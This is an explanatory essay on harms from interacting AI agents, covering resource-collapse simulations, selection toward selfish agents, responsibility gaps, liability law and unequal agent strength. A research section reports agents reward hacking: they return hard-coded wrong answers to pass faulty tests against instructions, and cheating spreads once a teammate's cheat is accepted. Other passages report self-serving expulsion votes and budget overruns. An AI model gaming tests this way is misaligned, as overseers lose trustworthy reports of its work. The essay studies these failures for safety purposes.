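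To illustrate miscoordination, Hammond and colleagues trained two copies of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on different driving rules. One learned to pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, as in America, and the other learned to pull over to the left, as in India. A third model described traffic scenes to them, and each then chose what to do. The two trained models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without this training failed in 2 of 40. Both rules are meant to let the emergency vehicle through, and each works well among drivers who share it.

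The researchers deliberately built in the incompatibility, and the models are several generations old. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as agents get better at communicating, except where communicating takes too much time or too many resources. Newer work suggests that this exception matters. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) had two copies of one model try to collect eight balls within ten steps without exchanging messages. In one version, a ball counted only if exactly one agent chose it. With the models' randomness switched off, the agents never completed the task. They reasoned alike, picked the same ball, noticed the collision, and corrected themselves in the same way. Naming one "Leader" and the other "Follower" made no difference.

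Randomness helps only partly. Two agents that draw from the same distribution over eight balls will choose different balls at most seven times in eight, and the odds get worse as fewer balls remain. In another version of the task, where a ball counted only if both agents chose it at once, randomness hurt performance. Yuan and colleagues got much better results by having each agent work out from the scene what the whole team should do, then do the part its label implied. So this kind of failure has a technical remedy, at least when the agents share a goal and someone has given them different labels.

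### Shared resources

Conflict is harder to remedy, and researchers have studied it mostly through shared resources. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents choose their catches privately, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit, so the agents can together take 50 tons a month indefinitely. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses permanently. Two other scenarios, a pasture and a polluted river, use the same arithmetic.

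GPT-4o did best of the 15 models tested, keeping the resource going for all 12 months in 53.3% of runs. Many of the weaker ones exhausted it in the first month. Communication between the agents reduced overuse by 21%. When a newcomer that cared only about its own profit joined a settled group of four, GPT-4o's survival rate fell to 33.3%.

Newer models do better while fish are plentiful. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, ran a harsher version of the fishery with eight models from 2025 and 2026. Each agent needed seven units of fish per round, and any agent that could not meet that need dropped out permanently. The fishery lasted all 12 rounds, with at least one agent left, in 72.5% of runs. Results varied widely between models. With GPT-5.4 Mini, all five agents survived every run, while Claude Haiku 4.5 groups emptied the lake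 every time, after fewer than three rounds on average. When the agents could write binding rules and vote on them, the Haiku groups survived in four runs out of five, and the survival rate across all models rose to 85%.

Scarcity undid most of this. Rehm shrank the lake until it could yield only 28 units a round, enough for four agents but not five. The fishery then lasted in 20% of runs without self-made rules and 25% with them. The agents did recognize that they could expel someone. Across all the standard games, laws that would expel a named member made up 17% of proposals, but only 1.6% of those passed. Many people would think well of an agent that refuses to expel a colleague, but here the refusal usually ended with every agent losing its livelihood. The motives were mixed, though. Agents running on one model approved expulsion laws they had proposed themselves 85% of the time when the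 law would expel another agent, and 3% of the time when it would expel the proposer.

In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) found a similar threshold with a shared energy reserve. Four copies of a model played households that have surplus electricity by day and need more at night. Each had to keep its own supply running and could not communicate with the others. Copies of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 all preserved the reserve as long as demand did not exceed its maximum refill rate. When demand was 20% above that rate, all of them overdrew the reserve, and within five to seven rounds it fell below the level at which it refills fastest.

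These results only partly support the claim that faithful agents can do collective harm. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also calculated that purely self-interested households would have sustained the reserve if they had given reasonable weight to the future. Piatti and colleagues attribute most collapses in GovSim to agents that failed to think through the long-term effects of their catches. An agent that ruins its own principal's supply within a few rounds has served that principal badly, and a more far-sighted one might do better. This explanation does not apply to the booking agents, because foresight would not change what is best for their principals in a single round.

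### Why restraint loses ground

People choose their agents and can replace one that disappoints them. *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach and Law, 2026) illustrates the consequences with a story about a hundred fishing boats. On their way out, the captains hear a radio warning that whales are in the area, and 90 boats turn back. The other ten carry on and return with a catch. The captains who turned back have empty holds, and Bariach and Law ask how many of them will turn back next time. The risk of a fine or a bad reputation gives human captains some reason to heed the warning, but agents often face neither.

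In the booking example, this pressure arises because principals whose agents run a batch finish exactly 3 ahead of those whose agents hold back, however many agents run one. Anyone who compares results with another principal will therefore conclude that the restrained agent is the worse product. A principal who switches gains 2.5, while the other nine lose 4.5 between them. All ten can switch because of the results they see and each end up at −2.

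The captains' case is harder in one respect, because the harm falls on the whales. Overloading the website hurts the principals, so they all have a reason to want a limit. But the captains as a group do better by fishing, so only conscience or an outside authority would stop them.

Willis and colleagues tested selection of this kind in a simulation. Three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini) wrote strategies for three social dilemmas, with instructions to favour either their own welfare or the group's, and then turned the strategies into code. The resulting agents were run by 512 simulated users. Each user repeatedly compared earnings with another user chosen at random, and tended to copy that user's model and instruction if that user had earned more.

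When the agents played in groups of 64, selfish instructions took over in all three games. On a scale from the worst possible total (0%) to the best (100%), welfare fell to 4% in the public-good game, 23% in the disaster-prevention game and 15% in the shared-resource game. In groups of four, the figures were 65%, 57% and 91%. A small group sometimes consists entirely of cooperative agents by chance and does so well that other users copy its instructions, but a group of 64 almost never has only cooperative agents.

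The simulated users cared only about payoffs, and the agents could not talk to or recognise one another. Brand loyalty and the trouble of switching would slow the process among real users. The results are better evidence of the direction of the pressure than of where any real market will end up, but that direction is what one would expect from the arithmetic.

### Cheating that spreads

Agents in a social dilemma behave the same way in a group as they would if tested alone, but interaction can also change how an agent behaves. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents from six frontier models and fixed the design and predictions of each experiment in advance.

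The agents received programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. They were told not to bypass tests or write code aimed at particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if the task was impossible. Agents that stayed honest either handed in a working solution and accepted the failed test, or pointed out that the test was wrong. A cheating agent wrote code that returned the wrong answer needed to pass the test.

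When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid also placed agents in teams with a shared record of what each teammate had submitted and whether the automated check had accepted it. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In the first round, when the record was still empty and agents had no example to follow, 33% cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions stating that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. When lone agents read the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated.

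Catching a cheat did not always stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. A warning from an honest teammate worked well if it came early. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, but 82% copied one that the check had already accepted.

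Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each able to see the work of six neighbours, and put one persistent cheater in each network. Submissions carried no labels. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The share of cheaters reached 30% within a few rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but stayed at 12% when they posted warnings.

Agents may take an accepted cheat as permission, which would explain why the label mattered so much. Any cheat also gives them working code for a problem that no honest solution can pass, which would explain why they copied even rejected cheats. Both effects probably contribute, but the second makes the finding somewhat less alarming, since most real tasks have an honest solution that works.

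The habit did not always last either. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat often cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation (70%, against 32% of those that had seen an empty record), but the difference largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes. In the networks, no agent cheated on the second problem. Most of the experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid cites other work in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than a GPT model did, so which model copies cheats more may depend on the setting.

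The cheating agents broke an explicit rule, so they were not well-behaved in the way the booking agents are. But a developer who tested Luna alone would have seen it cheat only rarely, even though it cheated almost every time once a teammate had got away with it. An agent's good behavior when tested alone is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave in a team.

### Is this a problem of alignment?

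A natural objection is that the fault lies with the website rather than the booking agents. If the website charged 4.5 for every batch, which is the harm a batch does to the other nine principals, each faithful agent would hold back. On this view, the failure is in institutions rather than alignment. Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues also emphasize institutions, arguing that aligned individuals are not enough and that groups of agents must be designed too.

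This objection correctly diagnoses the booking example. If alignment means the match between an agent and its principal, the ten agents are fully aligned, so improving their alignment would not help. The objection therefore supports the claim. It is wrong only if it implies that the agents' own dispositions don't matter once the rules are good, because rules have gaps. *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two firms whose agents develop software together. A contract can require each agent to contribute something, but if nobody can observe effort, each agent can still do as little as the contract allows.

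Huang and colleagues prove that every available rule leaves some loss in situations of this kind. Their proof assumes that under any of these rules, self-interested agents will sometimes not choose what is best for the group, and the conclusion follows almost immediately. How much the theorem matters depends on how often real rules are this limited. Huang and colleagues accept that the theorem fails where a contract can cover everything, but few contracts do. Institutions can also cause harm themselves. In Vaid's teams, the official check accepted the cheats, and agents took the acceptance as a reason to copy them.

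If rules have gaps, perhaps agents should care about everyone's good and not only their principal's. Huang and colleagues model such an agent as one that adds to its own payoff the group's total payoff multiplied by a weight, λ. In the booking example, running a batch raises the agent's own payoff by 2.5 and lowers the total by 2, so the agent holds back once λ exceeds 1.25. At that threshold, the agent counts a loss to a stranger at a little over half of the same loss to its own principal, which is not extreme altruism. In their GovSim experiments, such agents gained more and preserved the resource more often than selfish ones, with every model and type of contract they tried.

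Getting people to use prosocial agents is difficult. If nine agents are prosocial and one is selfish, the selfish agent's principal gets a payoff of 2.5 and every other principal gets −0.5, so selection favors the selfish agent. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that selfish agents can exploit prosocial ones unless an agent can prove to others that it is cooperative. A developer whose model runs most of the agents could remove the problem among copies of that model by making restraint the default, but it would risk losing customers to a developer that did not.

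Good intentions also don't guarantee coordination. In Willis and colleagues' shared-resource game, groups of 64 Gemini agents achieved only half the possible welfare even when every agent had instructions to favour the group. In Yuan and colleagues' study, agents with identical goals still reached for the same ball.

More capable agents might instead negotiate their way out, as people often do. Talking helped in GovSim, and an agent that can foresee a collapse has a reason to propose a limit. But capability also makes an agent better at seeing that it can gain by taking more. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* reports that recent models consistently chose the selfish action in social dilemmas played only once, with or without extended reasoning. It also cites research in which models optimised for stronger reasoning cooperated less. Hammond and colleagues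 expect that conflict, unlike miscoordination, may get worse as AI systems improve.

Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, suggest why skill at solving tasks may not carry over to settings with other agents. Developers usually train an agent as though its environment were fixed. Once the agent is in use, others adapt to it, so it meets situations unlike those it learned from. A bargaining agent trained on last year's sellers, for example, will face sellers whose agents have learned to exploit it.

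Negotiation also needs more than skill. The ten booking agents would have to find one another, agree to hold back and keep to it. In a single round, each could still gain 2.5 for its principal by breaking the agreement. Better agents could solve this where they meet repeatedly and can see who took what, or where someone enforces their promises. Extended reasoning did help in Rehm's shrunken lake, where the share of runs that lasted without anyone starving rose from 2.5% to 27.5%. However, the agents had reduced their own number in every one of those successful runs. Negotiators can also reach an agreement that harms someone absent, as the captains would if they all agreed to ignore the whales.

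## Who is responsible when many agents cause a harm

If ten faithful agents overload a website, or a hundred captains agree to ignore the whales, people will ask who is responsible. "Responsible" can mean several things, and a small case from 2011 helps to distinguish them.

In *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, the biologist Michael Eisen recounts that a researcher in his laboratory wanted to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. Amazon listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones from $1,730,045.91. The sellers of the new copies, profnath and bordeebook, used pricing programs. Once a day, profnath's program set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook's program set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's. Eisen guesses that profnath wanted to slightly undercut its rival, while bordeebook had no copy and needed a margin to buy one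 if someone ordered it.

Each rule made sense alone, but together they multiplied both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, every day. At that rate, a price of $135 passes $23 million in 51 days. The higher price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on April 18. A day later, profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon fell to $134.97.

Someone is causally responsible for a result if they helped bring it about, as both sellers did. Blame also requires that a person did something wrong without a good excuse. The sellers arguably deserve a little blame for running programs with no maximum price. Liability is a legal obligation to pay or accept a penalty, and does not always require blame. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* gives the example of parents who are liable for what their young children do. A duty to put things right can fall on someone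 who is neither to blame nor liable. Amazon could have taken the listings down, and perhaps should have, even if it had done nothing wrong.

### Two booksellers and a market crash

The pricing programs followed fixed formulas, so they were not AI agents, but their simplicity makes it easy to see who did what. Each seller chose a formula without choosing a price in the millions or knowing the other's formula. Both could have foreseen that a rule with no upper limit might go wrong if a rival's program also followed prices. Either seller could have stopped the spiral alone by entering a new price on any day of the several weeks it probably lasted.

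The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 differed in nearly all these respects. Baronchelli describes a large automated sell programme that interacted with high-frequency traders, firms whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second. US markets plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Boulanin, Blanchard and Lopes da Silva, in an essay for the peace research institute SIPRI, put the cost at about $1 trillion. Much of that loss was temporary, but anyone who sold near the bottom lost money to whoever bought.

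Here too, nobody chose a crash, though people chose to sell and chose their trading strategies. The crash was harder to foresee because each program's behavior depended on many others. A trader could know that automated selling sometimes triggers more selling without knowing that it would happen that afternoon. Stopping the crash was even harder, because switching off one program would probably have changed little, and switching off a program that was buying would have made the fall worse. Only someone with authority over the whole market could halt trading for everyone.

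Cancelling trades after a market crash can also take gains away from buyers who did nothing wrong, whereas correcting the price of an unsold book takes nothing from anyone.

### The responsibility gap and the problem of many hands

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" for machines that learn. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), he writes that a person can be responsible for an action only if she knows the relevant facts and can freely choose among alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the operator is responsible for the result if the machine behaves as the operating manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible if it does not.

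Machines that learn make it harder to assign responsibility. Matthias imagines an adaptive lift that leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The lift had changed its own program to suit the building's traffic, and the manufacturer could not have predicted what it would do that day. The responsibility gap consists of machine actions like this one, which nobody controls enough to take responsibility for.

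The booksellers' programs did not learn, and each owner could have worked out how his own program would respond to any price, but not what the rival would charge, because that depended on a formula he had never seen. Eisen, who could see both prices, inferred the formulas and predicted the next price to five significant digits. Interaction can therefore keep owners from foreseeing an outcome even when each program is predictable on its own. Agents built on language models are also unpredictable individually, the problem that worried Matthias. *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) calls systems of such agents "two-layered black boxes", with one opaque layer inside each agent and another in their interaction.

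A more exact definition of the gap is also hard to apply to harms that come from interaction. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) adopts the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich's definition, on which a gap occurs when something too simple to bear responsibility does X, nobody else is fully responsible for X, and a normal person who had done X would have been. But neither program alone raised the price from $135 to $23 million, since each took only one step a day. A harm that comes from interaction may not involve a single act for anyone to be responsible for, so it seems better to define the gap more broadly, as a harm for which no person seems to meet the usual conditions for blame.

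The problem of many hands predates AI agents. Thompson (1980) observed that because many officials contribute to a government's decisions in many ways, it is difficult to hold any one of them morally responsible. In *Designing Responsibility* (2017), he argues that we give up too soon on holding individuals responsible. On his account, an official is responsible if their act or omission was a cause of the outcome and they acted neither in ignorance nor under compulsion. Negligent ignorance is no excuse, so an executive who did not foresee a particular mistake can still be responsible if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely.

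Thompson also rejects the excuse "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have", because if it excused one person, it would excuse all the others too, and nobody would be responsible. But he concedes that giving everyone the blame they deserve often leaves a gap, since the harm can be far larger than all the individual faults put together. The booksellers are an example, since two small oversights produced an absurd price.

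Thompson's problem of many hands mostly concerns people in organisations, which have superiors, records and someone with the power to reorganise. Agents that act for different principals may have none of these. They can also pick up one another's methods, as Vaid's cheating programmers did. *Operational Agency* (2026) points out that when an agent does harm with a strategy it absorbed from thousands of others, it may be impossible to trace the conduct to any one person's choices.

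### Measuring each agent's contribution

The simplest test of causation is whether the outcome would have happened without the act. It works badly when many agents contribute. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, no single vote made a difference, so by this test no voter caused the victory.

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, replace the yes-or-no test with a degree of responsibility. Let *k* be the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on a given act. The degree of responsibility for that act is 1/(*k* + 1), or zero if the act was not a cause. In the 11–0 election, five other voters must switch to make the result 6–5, where one more switch would reverse it. So *k* is 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the vote was 6–5, *k* is 0 and each of the six winning voters has a degree of 1.

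Both booksellers have a degree of 1, because the spiral would have stopped if either had fixed a price. The degrees add up to 2 in this case, since they are not shares of a total.

Suppose all ten booking agents run a batch, but the website now crashes if six or more do. Four others must hold back before any one agent's choice decides whether the site crashes, so each agent has a degree of 1/5. Now suppose one firm owns five of the agents and makes a single decision for all five. If the firm holds back, only five batches remain and the site survives, so the firm has a degree of 1. Each of the other five agents still has 1/5. Counting agents instead of owners would miss the only party that could have prevented the crash by itself. The same reasoning applies to a developer whose model runs most of the agents in a market, if the developer could have changed how all of those agents behave.

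The measure captures how far an outcome depended on one act, even when many others would also have had to act differently to change it. But applying it requires knowing what every agent did and how the acts combined. Eisen could reconstruct the price spiral because the prices were public and he kept reloading the page. Private negotiations can't be reconstructed this way unless someone keeps records, a need that *AUDITA* (2026) aims to meet.

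Chockler and Halpern define a person's degree of blame as the degree of responsibility they should have expected, given what they knew. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one rifle holds live bullets and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, yet each has a degree of blame of 1/10. If bordeebook's owner thought there was one chance in ten that a rival's formula would set off a spiral, his degree of blame would also be 1/10. Chockler and Halpern add that what someone should have known may matter more than what they did know. Eisen learned that several companies were already selling pricing software to Amazon retailers, so a careful seller would have estimated a higher chance.

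Chockler and Halpern's measure of responsibility is useful for finding who made a difference, but much less useful for deciding what they deserve. By design, it leaves out intentions and the alternatives a person had, both of which matter morally. A seller who set up the spiral to embarrass a rival would get the same degree of responsibility as one who forgot to set a maximum. The measure also lowers a wrongdoer's score when others were ready to do the same thing. If Suzy's rock breaks a bottle that Billy's rock would have broken a moment later, Suzy's degree of responsibility is 1/2. That may fairly describe how much depended on her, but few people would halve a thief's sentence because a second thief was ready to steal the same thing.

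### Who should answer for it

Nobody seems to have bought the book at the inflated price, but suppose a university library's purchasing agent had bought bordeebook's copy for about $2,300 twelve days into the spiral. The library would have paid about $2,200 more than the price to which the copy later returned.

The obvious candidates are the principals, here the two sellers and the library. They chose to use the programs, they keep any gains, and they can set limits, such as a maximum price of $500. If they have to pay for mistakes, they have a reason to choose careful agents. But a principal can usually see very little of the agents that its own agent interacts with. It is also more reasonable to expect a bookselling business to know how pricing programs behave than to expect it of Ana, who only wanted a bicycle.

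Developers know their product better than its users do, and one correction from them can reach every copy. In the bookseller case, whoever wrote the software could have made it require confirmation before multiplying a price by a hundred. However, neither program malfunctioned, and each developer could say that its product worked until it interacted with the other one. List compares developers with parents, who shape their children but are not normally held responsible for what their children do as adults. The comparison is weaker for today's AI companies because they can keep updating a model and earning money from it long after release.

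Amazon is a good candidate for responsibility because it could see both prices from the start. A platform can also impose a limit that protects buyers whichever programs the sellers use. But Amazon set neither price, and a platform that had to answer for every deal would want control over all of them. Some agents also interact without a platform. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that no single operator can halt a failure that spreads through infrastructure shared by many organisations.

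Another possibility is to hold the agents responsible as a group. Christian List and Philip Pettit have long argued that some organisations are agents in their own right, with goals and beliefs that their members need not share. List gives the example of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found carelessness throughout the company, but the courts held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed to match the disaster. Holding the company itself responsible would have closed that gap. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes company law as a model for groups of AI agents.

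The two pricing programs fit this model poorly. On List's account, a collection counts as a group agent only if we need to attribute goals and beliefs to the whole to explain what it does, and two multiplications fully explain the price. A group that makes and votes on its own rules, as some of the agents in Rehm's fishery did, comes closer. But List also requires a responsible agent to be able to judge right and wrong, to have the information it needs and to control what it does. A company can meet these conditions because it has procedures for weighing objections and acting on them, which most populations of agents lack.

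Thompson points out that when an organisation is punished, its members feel the consequences. A group of software agents has only the money someone gives it, so a fine falls on either its principals or nobody. List therefore suggests that society might require assets or insurance before it allows autonomous systems into high-stakes work. This requirement is most useful for agents without an identifiable owner. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) raises the problem of such agents in arguing for ways to hold the AI itself accountable. For agents with owners, the requirement mostly determines which people must provide the money.

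List would permit such systems only if they are fit to bear responsibility themselves or a legal representative takes on all of it. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects that requiring moral competence is too demanding when there are other ways to check an AI system's quality. It also argues that transferring liability to another party fills the gap only if there is an independent reason to make that party responsible. The second objection seems right, because a contract can settle who will pay without making the payer blameworthy.

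Finally, it may be that no one is responsible. Matthias describes a technician who remotely steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with a 20-minute signal delay, and loses it in a hole. We blame nobody, and society absorbs the cost through taxes or insurance. That is reasonable when everyone has taken proper care. But if we accept it too readily, firms could keep the profits from their agents while strangers bear the losses.

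### Whether there is a gap at all

Some philosophers deny that the gap Matthias described exists. Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, argues that our practices of holding one another responsible are flexible enough to cover new technology. Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp argue that a harm caused by a machine is either blameless, in which case no responsibility is missing, or the indirect fault of people such as its designers or regulators. List thinks gaps are possible, but doubts that unpredictability alone excuses anyone, since someone decided to release the unpredictable machine.

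The sceptics are right about the booksellers, who could easily have set a maximum price. People who leave out such a basic check are at fault, even if only slightly.

The original version of the booking example is harder, because each batch only slowed the site a little. Each principal wanted a good deal, broke no rule and may not have known that nine others were doing the same. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp could say that the harm is blameless and that there is no responsibility gap. That seems fair on the first day. But every principal is still worse off than necessary, and finding no one to blame doesn't give anyone a reason to fix the problem.

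Thompson proposes making particular people responsible in advance for overseeing a system and correcting its faults. They need enough knowledge to spot a problem and enough independence to act on it. If the website's operator had this responsibility and did nothing after the first slowdown, it would be to blame for the second. The same applies to sellers who use pricing programs, since no seller who has read Eisen's account can claim that a price spiral is unforeseeable.

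### How the law would divide the loss

A court would first ask whether the library is bound by its purchase. Under agency law, an agreement that an agent makes within its authority binds the principal, and an employer is generally liable for wrongs that an employee commits on the job. Software is not a legal person, so it cannot be an agent in quite this sense, but the law will usually treat a purchase made through it as the user's own. Unless the library can show that the price was a mistake the law allows it to undo, it is bound by the $2,300 purchase and bears the loss.

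To recover its loss, the library would need a claim against someone else. A negligence claim requires that the defendant owed the victim a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused foreseeable harm. The library's claim would probably fail on the first requirement, because sellers do not normally owe buyers a duty to charge a sensible price, and courts are reluctant to compensate purely financial losses.

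But suppose a court accepted it and found bordeebook 75% at fault, because its formula pushed the price up, and profnath 25%. If liability is only several, bordeebook owes $1,650 and profnath owes $550. If bordeebook is bankrupt, the library recovers $550 and loses the rest. If liability is joint and several, the library can collect the full $2,200 from either seller, and the one that pays can try to recover the other's share. Profnath, rather than the library, then bears the $1,650 loss if bordeebook is bankrupt. A court might also reduce the award because the library's agent should have noticed that the price was absurd.

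Joint and several liability suits cases where the victim cannot tell who did what, because it leaves the defendants to settle that among themselves. This seems fair with two sellers, but with thousands of traders, as in the Flash Crash, it could make one wealthy firm pay for a crash that would have happened without that firm. Several liability avoids this problem, but victims would have to pursue thousands of firms for tiny sums.

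Negligence is also limited when everyone took reasonable care. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether it is still an adequate framework if care cannot remove the risk that agents will harm third parties. However, Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, warns companies that jurors may treat an agent's unexpected conduct as foreseeable and as evidence of poor safeguards. The alternative is strict liability, under which owners or operators pay for the harm their systems cause even if they were careful. This ensures that someone compensates the victim, but when several systems interact, courts must still determine whose system caused the harm.

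Lawmakers have so far concentrated on harm by a single company's AI. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since January 2026, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This removes the defence that Matthias's gap would otherwise offer. But defendants may still dispute causation and foreseeability, and present evidence that other people or companies were at fault. Bordeebook could therefore still blame profnath, though not its own program. According to JD Supra's *California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense*, a Texas law that took effect the same day puts more weight on intentional misconduct. That law would be even less useful against harms that nobody intended.

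In June 2026, a German court held Google liable for false statements in its AI search summaries. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) describes how the court rejected the defence that users can check the answers themselves. The case concerned what an AI system wrote, not what an agent did, but the ruling, like California's law, did not let the company avoid responsibility by distancing itself from its system.

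US federal law is less settled. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the Trump administration prefers to keep AI companies careful through lawsuits rather than new rules. But the main federal law against hacking requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acted on its own. The law professor Gabriel Weil warned that an agent might do something that would be criminal if a person did it, and that no one would be liable under current law.

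Two proposals from autumn 2026 would change this. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make operators and developers of agents liable for hacking, with criminal and civil penalties, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. Stanciuc describes the developer's duty under the bill as setting reasonable limits on a model's hacking skills. A draft from Representative Lori Trahan goes further and would hold developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. That would help a victim who can trace the harm to one developer's agent. Someone harmed by the combined actions of two agents would still have to show what each contributed, and each developer could argue that its agent was harmless until it interacted with the other.

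## Fairness between people whose agents differ in strength

Suppose Ana's agent negotiates better than Ben's and buys his bicycle for €310 instead of €340. Neither agent has broken a rule and Ben has no claim against anyone, but he is €30 worse off because Ana had the stronger agent. In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026) use the title phrase for differences in power and outcomes that come from unequal access to agents, or from differences in the agents' quality or number.

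Access depends on whether a suitable agent is available where a person lives, and whether they can afford it and know how to use it. It also depends on whether other companies allow agents to use their services. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) points out that Amazon, WhatsApp and others restrict automated access in their terms of service, so a person's agent may be unable to use the same shops they do. Agents also differ in quality, which includes their intelligence, speed and reliability, the tools they can use, and their disposition, such as how hard they bargain.

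The number of agents each person has matters even when all the agents are equally good. Suppose 100 people each send one agent to enter a draw for a concert ticket, and one more person sends 100. That person has a 1 in 2 chance of winning, and each other person's chance falls from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 200.

Researchers have long studied the digital divide between people who have computers and internet access and people who don't. People with slow connections were at a disadvantage, but a neighbour's fast connection seldom made theirs slower. Agents often compete directly. Suppose a premium agent costs €5 per purchase and moves the price €20 in its owner's favour when the other side has a basic one. If only Ana upgrades, she gains €15 and Ben loses €20. If Ben upgrades too, the price returns to €340, and each of them has paid €5 to the company that sells the agents for no benefit. Upgrading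 is still the better choice for each of them, whatever the other does, so this is another social dilemma.

### Project Deal

The best evidence on how much people lose by having a weaker agent comes from Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). For a week in December 2025, the company ran a market in which AI agents traded the personal belongings of 69 employees at its San Francisco office. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to trade, at what prices and in what style, and their answers became their agent's instructions. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents posted listings and haggled on Slack, and no human approved a deal or stepped in.

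Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each participant's agent had an even chance of running on Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. One of the all-Opus markets was real. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and people then met to exchange the goods.

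The table shows the estimated effect of having Opus instead of Haiku. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the choice of model had no effect.

| Outcome | Effect of having Opus | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deals completed per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Price received for the same item | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 |
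| Satisfaction with a deal (1 to 7) | +0.22 | 0.378 |

The stronger model was worth about 13% of the average price of $20.05 to a seller and 12% to a buyer. One seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was.

Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no detectable difference. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but their asking prices were also about $26 higher, and the effect was not statistically significant once Anthropic accounted for that. Aggressive buyers did not pay less.

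Participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Opus's deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku's averaged 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 ranked their Haiku results higher.

Baronchelli comments that participants could see the deal they got but not the one they might have got. That is true of a real market but not quite of the experiment, because Anthropic showed participants the results of all four markets before they answered. They still expressed no clear preference for the stronger agent's work, perhaps because each market gave them a different bundle of goods and a few dollars are easy to miss among a dozen trades.

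The evidence that people did not notice is weaker than the evidence that they lost money. At least 20 of the 28 people would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate preference. An average near 4 can also result from deals that were unfair in opposite directions.

The participants were volunteers from the company that makes both models, trading with colleagues for small stakes. Someone selling a house would probably examine the deal more closely. Anthropic also notes that its price estimates may be too high if Opus agents simply found better opportunities. But participants in the mixed markets were assigned a model at random, so those who did worse had done nothing to deserve it.

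### Other contests between unequal agents

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) simulated deals for larger sums, with nine models negotiating over electronics, vehicles and property. Buyers with a weaker model paid about 2% more than in deals where both sides used the strong model DeepSeek-R1, and sellers with a weaker model received 9.5% less on average. The smallest model in the main comparison, Qwen2.5-7B, also exceeded its user's budget in nearly 12% of cases, compared with under 3% for the strongest models. Such breaches were more common when the budget was low, so they would mostly hurt people with little money.

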